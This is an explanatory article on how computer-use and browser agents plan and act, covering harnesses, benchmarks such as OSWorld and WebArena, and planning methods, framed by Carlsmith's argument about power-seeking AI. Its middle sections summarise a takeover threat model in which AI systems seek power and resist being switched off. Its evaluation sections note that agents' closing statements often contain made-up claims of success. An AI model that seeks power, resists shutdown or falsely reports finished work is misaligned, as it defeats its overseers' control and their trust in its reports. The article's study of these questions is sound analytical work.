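# Computer-use and browser agents: forming plans and carrying them out

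## How agents that operate a screen work

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the same interface that people use. It receives pictures of the screen and responds with clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only in a web browser, and it may read a page's code as well as its picture. Users state their tasks in ordinary language, such as "find a hotel", "rename these files" or "put this figure in that table". *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, reviews 87 such agents from the research literature of 2018 to 2024. It counts systems that carry out actions themselves, even by writing a short script, but not chatbots that only explain which button to press.

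Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface, a set of commands that the software's maker publishes. Many business systems lack one, and agents that operate a screen are appealing because they can use these systems anyway.

Research prototypes came first, among them SeeAct, a browser agent from early 2024. In October 2024 Anthropic gave its general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ability to move a cursor and type. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and taught it to count the pixels between the cursor and its target. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a service that carried out tasks in a browser using a specialised model introduced in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with computer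 use built in. As of late 2026, computer use is a standard feature of both companies' general models.

### The loop

All these systems work in a loop. The user gives an instruction. The agent receives an observation of the screen, reasons about it, and issues an action. The action changes the screen, and the cycle repeats with a new observation until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

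Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on a world it sees only in part. At step $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$, which covers every open file, running process and unsaved edit. The agent gets an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the computer moves to a new state. In its barest form, as Sager and colleagues write it, the agent's rule for picking is

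$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction and $\pi$ is a probability distribution over actions. The rule does not take history into account, so an agent that followed it strictly could not tell whether it had already sent a form if the screen looked the same before and after. Most practical agents therefore keep some record of earlier screens and actions.

An agent can observe the screen through screenshots. A browser agent can also read the page's code, which is complete but long. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of more than 1,100 elements per page. A third option is the accessibility tree, a structured list of what is on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers. Each entry gives an element's role (button, link, text field), its label and some of its properties.

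What an agent observes affects how it specifies an action. An agent that sees only a picture of the screen has to give coordinates, as in "click at 300, 540", while one that receives a list of elements can name an entry. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) numbers every element, so the agent reads "[1582] Add to Cart" and answers "click [1582]". Besides clicking, agents can usually type, press key combinations, scroll and drag. Xie and colleagues added three special actions: WAIT, DONE, and FAIL for a task that the agent judges impossible.

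The model usually writes out some reasoning after it observes the screen and before it acts. OpenAI says its 2025 model reasons in text about its next steps, using current and past screenshots and actions, and that this improves its results.

Early versions of the loop allowed one action per turn, but current ones allow a batch. The model might return a click, a line of typing and a request for a screenshot together, which saves two rounds of waiting but means the model types before it has seen where the click landed. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, therefore tells developers to run a batch in order, stop at the first failure and report the remaining actions as not executed. The model then replans on its next turn. This catches actions that could not run, but a click on the wrong button can still come back as "OK", and only the next screenshot will reveal the mistake.

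### What stays out of view

A screenshot shows little beyond the foreground application, a case Sager and colleagues use to explain the difference between an observation and a state. The lower half of a long page is missing, and so is the document behind the current window. Even what is visible can be ambiguous. In an example from *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), the word "Send" is visible, but the picture usually does not show whether it belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke. Accessibility data can often supply this information, but real applications expose accessibility trees that are incomplete, out of date or wrong, and a drawing canvas or a remote desktop may expose almost nothing.

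Most agents can also miss brief changes on the screen, because they take a screenshot after each action and assume that nothing moves in between. Anthropic compared its 2024 model's view to a flipbook, since the model sees a series of still images and can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between them. The agent therefore has to infer much of the current state from what it saw earlier and from what it expects its own actions to have done.

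### The harness and the step limit

The model operates the computer only through a harness, the software that takes the screenshots, passes them to the model, carries out the actions the model returns, and keeps whatever memory the agent has. OpenAI's *Computer use*, another guide for developers, likens the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

A harness can restrict or expand the actions available to a model. One of OpenAI's sample programs lets the model only take screenshots and left-click a single control. Other harnesses let the model write and run code, so it can loop over a hundred rows in one turn. For GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, OpenAI recommends running code over individual mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* introduced a browser tool that gives the model the page's structure along with a screenshot, so it can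 act on a particular field instead of a screen position. All of these changes can affect how capable the agent appears, even though the model stays the same.

The harness also determines when to stop an unfinished run. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their 2024 experiments. A limit like this stops agents that are repeating the same actions, but also those that are progressing slowly. OpenAI found that its 2025 model succeeded more often with more steps, so at least some runs that failed at a short limit needed longer. Limits from different years are also hard to compare, because an agent may do more in twenty turns of writing code than in twenty single clicks.

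### One cell in a spreadsheet

Suppose a household budget is open on the screen, with costs down the side and months along the top. The rent for March is listed as 400. The user writes, "Change the rent for March to 450 and save the file."

A plan is an ordered set of subgoals for reaching the user's goal, and a subgoal is an intermediate result. A sensible plan here has three subgoals: select the cell where the rent row meets the March column, change its value to 450, and save the file. Execution is everything between a subgoal and its effect. For the first subgoal, the agent chooses an action, such as "click cell D7". Grounding turns that description into an exact element or a pair of screen coordinates. The harness clicks there, and the next screenshot shows a border around D7. The agent then types 450, presses Enter, and presses Ctrl+S to save.

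A small window now opens with a question about whether to keep the file in its current format. The plan did not include this, so the agent has to replan, which means changing the rest of the plan when the computer does something the agent did not expect. Here it only needs to add one subgoal, answering the question. Throughout the task, the agent also needs state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of what it has done, what has changed and which constraints still hold. At this point, the new value is in, the file is not yet saved and the other cells must stay as they are. In some systems, one model, the planner, sets the subgoals and another, the executor, carries them out. In others, a single model does both.

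Any of these parts can fail while the others work. For example, an agent might make a planning error by planning to select the cell and change the value, but not to save the file. Even if it executes every click correctly and the screen shows 450, the file on the disk will still contain 400.

An agent can also have a complete plan but click one row too low. It means to enter 450 in D7, but its coordinates fall in D8, so it changes the household's electricity bill to 450. Its written reasoning would show no error. An agent that doesn't know the program well may instead double-click the right cell, which opens the old contents for editing, so typing 450 after the existing 400 produces 400450. Xie and colleagues named weak grounding, as in the first example, and poor operational knowledge, as in the second, as the main problems of the agents they tested in early 2024.

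Failures of state tracking can be harder to notice. The agent planned to save and entered the number correctly, but it records the save as done before doing it, and reports success. In the last case, the agent reaches the unexpected window but carries on as if the window were not there, pressing Ctrl+S repeatedly. Its original plan was reasonable and its keystrokes are accurate, but it does not revise the plan.

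### How a run is scored

Researchers mostly measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Three appear throughout the literature. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop that runs in a virtual machine and includes office programs, mail, a browser and an image editor. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Mind2Web pairs more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites with recordings of how people carried them out.

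Each OSWorld task comes with a script that checks the machine's final state. The script fetches the relevant evidence, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and compares it with what the task required. WebArena does much the same by inspecting a site's database or the contents of its pages. When the task is a question, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, using a language model to judge answers that can be worded in many ways.

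Checking only the result lets an agent succeed by any route, but the score doesn't show which one it took. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld's tasks one by one, gives the example of a task to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it. An agent can do this with a few lines of Python and hardly use the spreadsheet program. The checking scripts can also miss mistakes. One task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In some tasks, OSWorld's software saves the open file before the check, so an agent that didn't save it would still pass.

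Mind2Web gives the agent a saved copy of a page and a list of the actions so far, and the agent has to predict the next action. The scorer compares each prediction with what the person did in the recording. Every step gets a score, but a saved page cannot respond to an action that nobody recorded, so the agent can't try another route or recover from an error. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

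Live sites change too often for fixed scripts to grade an agent's work, so Xue and colleagues had a language model judge the record of each run. The judge lists the task's requirements, rates every screenshot for relevance, and bases its verdict on the relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It ignores the agent's closing statement because the researchers found that such statements often contained made-up claims. The judge agreed with human markers about 85% of the time, which is good enough to rank agents, though individual verdicts remain open to dispute.

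A script or a judge of this kind can mark a run as failed without identifying the cause. In the spreadsheet task, the file still contains 400 whether the agent never planned to save, wrongly recorded the save as done or never answered the window, so a script that reads the file returns zero in each case. A single bad click is no easier to diagnose. Liu and colleagues list an outdated observation, an ambiguous target, an error in converting coordinates and an application that did not respond among the possible causes. Whether an agent failed to plan or failed to act also matters beyond engineering, because the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the ability to form and execute plans one of the conditions in his argument about power-seeking AI.

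## What the agentic planning condition asks for

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that AI systems might permanently take control of the world. By 2070, the argument goes, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three particular properties, and there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power on a large scale, together causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control, which will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six steps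 hold at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The three properties are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It has strategic awareness if its models of the world are good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would lead to. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. A system has agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans" to achieve its objectives, relying on models of the world.

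### Why the argument depends on planning

Power is useful for a very wide range of objectives. This gives a system a reason to gain and keep power, almost whatever its final goal is, but only if the system chooses its actions for their consequences.

A system without agentic planning may still do great damage. Carlsmith compares this to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it. Such passive harm is easier to contain because the system will not try to keep its power when people move to stop it, whereas a capable planner with the wrong objectives would work against them. This is also why Carlsmith emphasises planning and not just agency. People readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but they are less inclined to say that it is planning to.

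*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists a similar precondition, goal-directedness, which means pursuing goals consistently over long periods. One AI researcher interviewed for the review suspected that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. If so, the absence of power-seeking in those systems was weak evidence about whether later ones would seek power, and the point at which systems start to meet the condition matters a good deal.

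### Close enough to planning

Carlsmith's main example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. We usually think of such a person as having a model of the world that links actions to outcomes, and using it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

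People dispute whether human brains work like this. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that what goes on in a person is close enough to this description to justify using it to predict the person's behaviour, and he applies the same standard to machines. The definition therefore does not constrain the algorithm. A planner does not need to have an explicit list of goals or plan all the time.

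A system can be a planner even if none of its parts is. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates its chief executive's strategic work with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they pursue the company's earnings, though none does so on its own. By the same reasoning, an assessment of a computer-use agent should consider the planner, executor and harness together.

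In the household budget example from the previous section, an observer might assume that the agent plans to change March's rent to 450 and save the file. The observer can then predict what the agent would do in situations that never came up. If the rent were already 450, the agent would leave the cell unchanged. If the save command were missing from its usual menu, the agent would look for it elsewhere. An agent that behaves as predicted across many such changes is close enough to a planner to meet the standard, whatever is happening inside it.

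Carlsmith thinks AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi by searching ahead through possible moves, meets the condition. So does MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to search ahead, and so do various self-driving cars, as he understood them in 2021. Thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex, long-term strategies, because it might do this without representing the long-term consequences of its moves in anything like the required sense.

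He clarifies that a planner doesn't need any particular set of opportunities to act, so even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. It also doesn't need standing goals, because a system can become a planner once somebody gives it a task. An agent that operates a screen can therefore still qualify if it sits idle until a user types an instruction.

A system that merely generates plans does not meet the condition. Carlsmith imagines a language model that continues a document containing an excellent business plan after receiving its opening words. The model produces a plan, but not in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. A screen agent's written plan therefore isn't enough to show that the agent plans, because the text might not guide its clicks.

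### What "executes" could mean

The definition requires a system to execute its plans, but how strict this requirement is remains unclear. Executing a plan could mean acting on it, so that the system acts as it does because of the plan. It could also mean keeping to the plan, which requires the system to correct its actions when something pushes them off course, or it could mean succeeding.

Success is the easiest requirement to rule out. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so whenever one side won a game, the same program also lost it. It would be odd to say that only the winning side was planning. Someone can also plan and fail, as when the traveller to San Francisco misses the flight or the tree falls on the fence. Nor is success enough to show planning, since a thermostat succeeds nearly all the time without planning.

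The requirement of keeping to the plan works better. It fits a self-driving car, which steers constantly to stay on its route, but not AlphaZero, which searches again before every move and may abandon the line of play it preferred a moment earlier. AlphaZero sticks to the aim of winning rather than to a plan. A system that gives a single answer has no course to correct. The thermostat is again a problem, because it does nothing except make corrections.

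The requirement that a system act on its plan fits all the examples. AlphaZero plays the move that its search recommends. The car turns left because its route goes left. The business-plan generator does not meet the requirement, even if an entrepreneur follows the text exactly and becomes rich, because no plan determined which words the model produced. The thermostat does not meet it either, because it has no plan to act on.

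This reading is more demanding than it looks when a task is long. If a plan takes forty steps, the thirtieth action has to depend on it as much as the first. An agent that forms a good plan, follows it for six steps and then clicks on whatever looks promising has executed only six steps of the plan. So for long tasks, acting on a plan requires some of the same things as keeping to it.

Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), distinguishes the capability to plan from behaviour that planning actually drives. A language model might be able to produce effective plans and still write a particular reply without weighing its consequences. The essay also adds a condition called "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the system's later behaviour must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose. Its example of failure is a person who resolves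 to go to the gym every day and doesn't go.

The person in this example has let other priorities take over. Someone who sets out for the gym every morning but keeps boarding the wrong bus also never gets there, but that person's priorities have not changed. The essay's explanation of coherence concerns the first kind of failure, in which an AI later pursues a contradictory priority. Computer-use agents can fail in a way that falls between the two. If the user asked the agent to leave the other cells alone, and after forty steps the agent loses track of this and overwrites one, it has no rival priority, but the plan, which included that constraint, no longer governs what it does.

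In a follow-up essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith restates the coherence condition and says he thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation. His view has changed markedly since 2021, when he thought the systems of the time were some mixture of non-planning and strategically unaware.

### Where clumsiness belongs

If executing a plan does not require succeeding at it, an agent that keeps missing the button may still be a planner. Its misses are then a matter of advanced capability, which concerns how well a system does at a task.

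Carlsmith makes much the same distinction when he defines misaligned behaviour. An AI system built to make money on the stock market may lose money because it was wrong about which shares would rise. If it was trying to make money, the fault lies in its competence, not its objectives. He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate the two kinds of fault. Still, the system in this example is plainly pursuing an objective, despite its false belief and bad result.

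Distinguishing clumsiness from an inability to plan also matters in practice, because clumsiness can disappear very quickly. A model that misses small buttons when it has to give coordinates may do well once the harness lets it name the button instead. If poor aim counted as a failure to plan, this change of harness would turn a non-planner into a planner, even though the model still set and pursued subgoals in the same way. Anyone reassured by the model's supposed inability to plan would have been relying on its difficulty with clicking buttons.

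This line of argument has limits, because the "close enough" standard is about prediction, and enough errors would make prediction hopeless. The kind of error also matters. Suppose an agent clicks one row too low, sees that the wrong cell is selected, and tries again. An observer who assumes that the agent is planning will have predicted everything except where the first click landed. If the agent instead never notices, types 450 into the electricity bill, and reports that the rent is correct, its mistake is like the trader's, because it acts sensibly on a false belief. But if the agent's beliefs about the computer hardly ever respond to what is on the screen, it is doubtful that the agent is acting on a model of the world at all.

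AlphaGo, an earlier Go program that Carlsmith also counts as a planner, models only the Go board, so a planner's model can be very narrow. But AlphaGo's model is always up to date because the program receives the exact position of every stone. A computer-use agent has to infer much of the computer's state, and its plans are only as good as those inferences. Grounding errors are therefore better treated as limits on capability, while persistent failures to track state and replan bear much more directly on whether the agent meets the planning condition.

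### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and it helps describe cases where a system fails at something it is able to do. (This sense of competence is narrower than in the stock-market example, where it just means skill at getting results.) Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" and get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their memory and attention are limited. An English speaker who knows no Mandarin can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

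Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this to machines. Image classifiers had become notorious for confident mistakes, such as labelling a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. But these classifiers could answer only with a label from a fixed list, which had no entry for "looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction in an experiment, people's choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict, so some of the strangeness of the machine's mistakes had come from the restriction.

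The distinction need not assume that machines know things the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a language model lacks a capacity whenever it fails a test of that capacity, and they describe three other factors that may cause such a failure.

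The test may demand an ability it isn't meant to measure. Hu and Frank, for example, tested a language model's grammar both by asking it which of two sentences was better and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model can track grammar without being good at answering questions about it. For a screen agent, having to express every action as a pair of coordinates may be a similar extra demand.

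The model may also be allowed too little computation. Many models can solve some problems only when they write out their reasoning before answering. A limit of 15 steps on a task that needs 30 is a cruder restriction of the same kind.

Finally, one process inside the model may interfere with another. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that a network could learn a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. An agent might similarly have a sound plan but follow a habit from training instead, such as dismissing every dialog box that appears.

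Success can mislead just as easily. A student who cheats may pass without knowing the subject, and a program that looks up sums in an enormous table cannot add. This is one reason philosophers have long tied ability to trying. On this view, I can do something if I would do it were I to try. To apply this to an AI model, we also need the model to succeed reliably across many cases, under at least one suitable set of conditions, and we need some way to tell that it was trying. One way is to change the task. An agent that is trying to update March's rent should go to a different cell when the user asks for April's, and to the same cell when the user rewords the request. If it clicks D7 every time, it wasn't trying to update March's rent, even when D7 was the right cell.

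### When an excuse can be tested

An obvious objection is that if a defender can attribute every failure to performance, no result will ever show that an agent cannot plan. The defender can blame the mouse, then the screenshot, then the step limit, then the wording of the prompt. The claim that the agent has a hidden competence for planning then has no content.

The reply is that a proper excuse gives a cause, so we can predict what will happen when that cause is removed. Firestone describes two excuses that scientists tested this way. The first is that babies who drop their toys may know that things fall, but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows, which require no handling, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as expected if the excuse was right.

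Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak. They may have the capacity for language but the wrong vocal tract, in which case they should be able to learn a sign language. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

Firestone gives a machine example that resembles Nim's. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network could not clearly beat chance after a million. The usual explanations for such a gap do not apply here, because people's blurrier eyesight could not account for their advantage, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from,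 and nobody had tailored the pictures to human vision. A more accommodating test might still reveal the ability, but there are now fewer ways to explain the failure without concluding that the networks lack it.

Someone who attributes a computer-use agent's failures to poor mouse control should therefore expect the agent to succeed when given better mouse control. This aid has to meet two requirements for the test to be fair.

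Any demand removed must be separate from planning. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. This can be hard to settle, as in a dispute they discuss about analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people, or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code, and that counting is separate from analogy. Clicking is more clearly separate from planning, since someone who directs an assistant at the keyboard is planning just as much as someone who types. Remembering which steps are complete is much harder to separate, since the choice of the next step depends on it.

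The aid must also leave the planning to the agent. If a researcher supplies the next subgoal after every action, a successful run shows only that the agent can follow instructions.

A single run is weak evidence of whether an agent can plan. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because a random slip, an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. Evidence of a missing capability comes from consistent failure across similar items. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also asks whether it is fair to disregard errors when people make them but count them when models do. When a person forgets to save a file, we don't conclude that they are incapable of planning.

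### Three answers and what they predict

These agents may not plan at all. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, the best-known advocate of this view for language models in general, argues that the models produce plans by a kind of approximate retrieval, piecing together text that resembles plans in their training data. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* discusses approximate retrieval together with shortcut learning, in which a system gets the right answer from a misleading cue. In one case, a system for spotting skin cancer relied on whether the photograph included a ruler.

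If this answer is right, agents should do well on common tasks in common programs but fail when a tester changes a task's surface details and keeps its structure, for example by renaming the menus or reversing the usual order of two steps. Perfectly accurate mouse control should help little on unfamiliar tasks. Replacing the agent's written plan with a different one should often leave its actions unchanged.

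Retrieving a plan would not by itself settle whether an agent meets Carlsmith's condition, though. A commuter who takes the same train every morning also retrieves a plan, but still takes that train because of where it goes. Continuing a remembered routine when the screen shows that it no longer leads to the goal would count against planning. Dismissing an agent's method merely because people do it differently would also be a mistake, one that Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. They would instead judge the method by how general and flexible it is.

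Another answer is that the agents plan well and act badly. Xie and colleagues' 2024 diagnosis of weak grounding and poor knowledge of how programs work tends to support this. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini support the first half of this answer. They argue that language agents, in which a program around a language model stores beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, have states that function as beliefs and desires in producing action. Their argument covers whether plans guide such agents, but not how well the agents click.

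This answer predicts that an agent with a reliable way of clicking will succeed about as often as its plans are sound, and SeeAct did improve a great deal when people located the elements it described. The gain should be at least as noticeable in long tasks, which offer more chances to slip. Suppose that each step goes right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the agent cannot repair an error. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

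$$P(n) = p^n$$

An agent that makes an execution error on one step in fifty has $p = 0.98$. It completes 82% of ten-step tasks, 36% of fifty-step tasks and 13% of hundred-step tasks, even if its plans are flawless. So doing worse on long tasks is not, by itself, evidence that agents plan badly.

The remaining answer is that the agents plan to a degree, and that the degree falls as tasks get longer and as more of the relevant state is out of sight. The chance of a correct step would then depend on where in the run it comes and on what the agent must remember to get it right:

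$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n, \quad \text{with later } p_k \text{ tending to be lower}$$

Perfect mouse control should then fix failures on short tasks where everything is visible, but many long tasks should still fail. An accurate running record of what the agent has done should help with long tasks more than better mouse control would. If two tasks have the same number of steps, the one with more hidden state should be harder.

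This graded answer is consistent with Carlsmith's remark that similarity to human planning comes on a spectrum, which depends partly on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. It also fits the definition of capability in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, which counts a model as capable of a task if its probability of success is above some threshold. Tasks below the threshold divide into those the model sometimes solves and those it effectively never solves. An agent could be above the threshold on tasks of five steps and far below it on tasks of a hundred.

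These answers may also be true of different agents. If an agent fails because it misclicks on its fourth step, nobody can see whether it would have lost track of the task by the fortieth. More accurate clicking can therefore expose existing planning failures, and an agent that seemed in 2024 to plan well but act badly may have failed too early for its planning failures to show.

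## How agents form plans and predict the effects of their actions

An agent can plan before it acts, between subgoals, or again at every step. The later it plans, the more it has seen of the software, but the more actions it may have taken that it cannot undo.

### One step at a time, or a full list

The simplest agents keep no separate plan and run the loop of observing, reasoning and acting. Any plan exists only in the reasoning before each action, and the model may write a different one on the next turn. This suits unfamiliar software because the agent bases every decision on what is on the screen. But the agent has to call the model for every action. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent must also figure out the same website again for each task, and that errors build up over long runs. The agent also tends to take the first action the model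 suggests, without comparing it with others.

Alternatively, the model can use the instruction and the first screen to write a full, ordered list of subgoals, which an executor then works through. But the first screen shows very little of what the task will involve. If the user wants a flight that doesn't clash with any meetings, the agent can't choose dates until it has opened the calendar, and a fixed list can't be updated with what it finds there.

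*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that revises its plan after every subgoal. A manager model first turns the instruction and the current screen into a list of subgoals. A worker model takes the top one, chooses the clicks and keystrokes, and reports success or failure. The manager then uses the instruction, its earlier list and the newest screen to write a new list of what remains. In one run, the user asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but the settings had no option with exactly that name. The agent revised its plan and found the right setting.

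Agashe and colleagues compared this design with a version that revised its plan only when a subgoal failed. Revising after every subgoal raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points with a limit of 15 steps and by 6.2 points with a limit of 50. The comparison used only 65 OSWorld tasks, so these gains amount to three and four more completed tasks. The design fails when the manager misinterprets the request or uses wrong information about earlier subgoals. Inadequate plans were the most common cause of the failures the researchers examined, ahead of inaccurate clicks.

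### Trying a route and going back

Tree search lets an agent try one route and go back if it fails. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses depth-first search, treating each state of the screen as a point in a tree and each action as a branch to another state. At each state, the agent picks an action it has not yet tried there. When none remain, it goes back to the nearest earlier state that still has an untried action.

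The agent has three parts. A planner receives the task, the current screen and the approaches that have already failed, and returns a list of subtasks, each marked as pending or completed. An executor carries out the subtasks by clicking and typing. After each action, a tracker updates the marks, adjusts the remaining subtasks, and decides whether to continue, go back, give up or finish. Lu and colleagues let the agent go back several steps because they found that when an agent notices an error, it usually made the mistake before its last action.

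The full system completed 28.2% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps. It completed 26.3% without the ability to go back and 23.6% without the tracker. The version without the tracker made a plan at the start and never updated it, much like the fixed list described above. Keeping the plan up to date seems to have mattered at least as much as being able to go back, although the differences are only about ten and seven tasks. The agent went back by taking further actions on the computer, and about a third of these attempts did not reach a usable state.

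### A program written from a map

Zhong and colleagues have an agent crawl a web application before the task begins and map its types of page, the operations available on each, and where each operation leads. Two forum pages with different posts count as the same state if they have the same structure, so the map stays small even when the site has a lot of content.

The model receives a task and the relevant operations, and writes a short program. In one task, the agent must find whoever posted most recently in a forum and count that person's comments with more downvotes than upvotes. The program opens the forum, sorts the posts by date, opens the first one, goes to the author's comments, reads the votes and counts. Ordinary software then searches the map for any missing steps between pages and replaces each operation with the stored clicks. The program usually runs to the end without further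 planning.

On 655 WebArena tasks, this system, which writes its plan in one go, succeeded 91.2% of the time and took 27 seconds per task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the same underlying model to operate the browser step by step, and it succeeded 82.7% of the time and took 87 seconds per task. But the system's higher success rate depended on having a good map of the sites. In a warm-up, it ran one task from each of the benchmark's templates and corrected its map whenever something failed. With the map as first crawled, it succeeded only 73.1% of the time, and on GitLab it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Code.

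Even a good map does not contain the results of a search that hasn't been run yet. The program has to fix its search terms in advance, so it can't try another word when the results are useless. About 22 of the remaining failures came from this limitation, and a similar number from ambiguous instructions.

### Why looking ahead is hard

A chess program knows the rules, so it can work out the exact result of a move before making it. A computer-use agent has no such rules for a website it has never visited. It could click to find out, but Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a single shopping site offers many actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as submitting an order or changing privacy settings. Earlier tree-search agents got around this on test websites by resetting the site and repeating their actions up to the point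 they wanted to return to, but an agent can't reset a real shopping site.

The agent therefore needs a world model, meaning whatever lets it predict what an action will change. Gu and colleagues used an ordinary language model, GPT-4o, for this. Their agent, WebDreamer, proposes several actions, and the language model describes in a sentence or two what each would do to the page. It then scores each imagined result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and averages the scores over several attempts. The agent carries out the winner:

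$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \ \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

Here $o_t$ is the current screen and $\text{sim}$ is the imagined result of action $a$. After acting, the agent sees the real next screen and starts again from there.

On VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks depend on images, predicting the results of candidate actions before choosing one raised success from 17.6% to 23.6%. Tree search, which actually visited the pages, reached 26.2% but took about four times as long. On a sample of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, where the websites are live and tree search is not feasible, prediction raised success from 26% to 37%. Ranking the candidate actions without predicting their results helped only a little, so the predictions seem to have been useful. But they had to be reasonably good, since the agent did no better on VisualWebArena than one that never looked ahead when a small,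 untrained model made the predictions.

The benefit shrank when the agent imagined two or three steps ahead instead of one. The model kept proposing actions that suited the task but were not available on the page it had just imagined. Every imagined route therefore looked fairly promising, which made it harder for the agent to choose between them.

### Can models predict the next page?

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict how an action would change a web page. They recorded people carrying out 100 WebArena tasks. They then showed a model a page from a recording and the action the person took, and asked it which of two pages came next. The wrong option was a page from the same recording with very similar wording. Guessing would score 50%. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75%, far below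 people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance.

They also tested whether the models chose better actions when shown where each one would lead. Each model had to pick the right action from ten candidates. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page. When it also saw the result of each action, it chose correctly 73% of the time, so it could often recognise a good outcome that it could not have predicted.

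GPT-4o did badly on Chae and colleagues' test, which required telling similar pages apart. It was still a useful predictor for Gu and colleagues, perhaps because an agent that is ranking actions needs only a rough idea of where each one leads.

Poor predictions can also lower an agent's success rate. Chae and colleagues trained a small model to describe what an action would change. On 200 tasks, an agent succeeded 22% of the time with these predictions, 18% with no predictions, and 14.5% when the model had to write out the entire next page instead of just the changes. Of 50 wrong predictions the researchers read, 42% included something made up, such as a product that the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a control works. For example, the model predicted that a search would find the right items when the old search text was still in the box.

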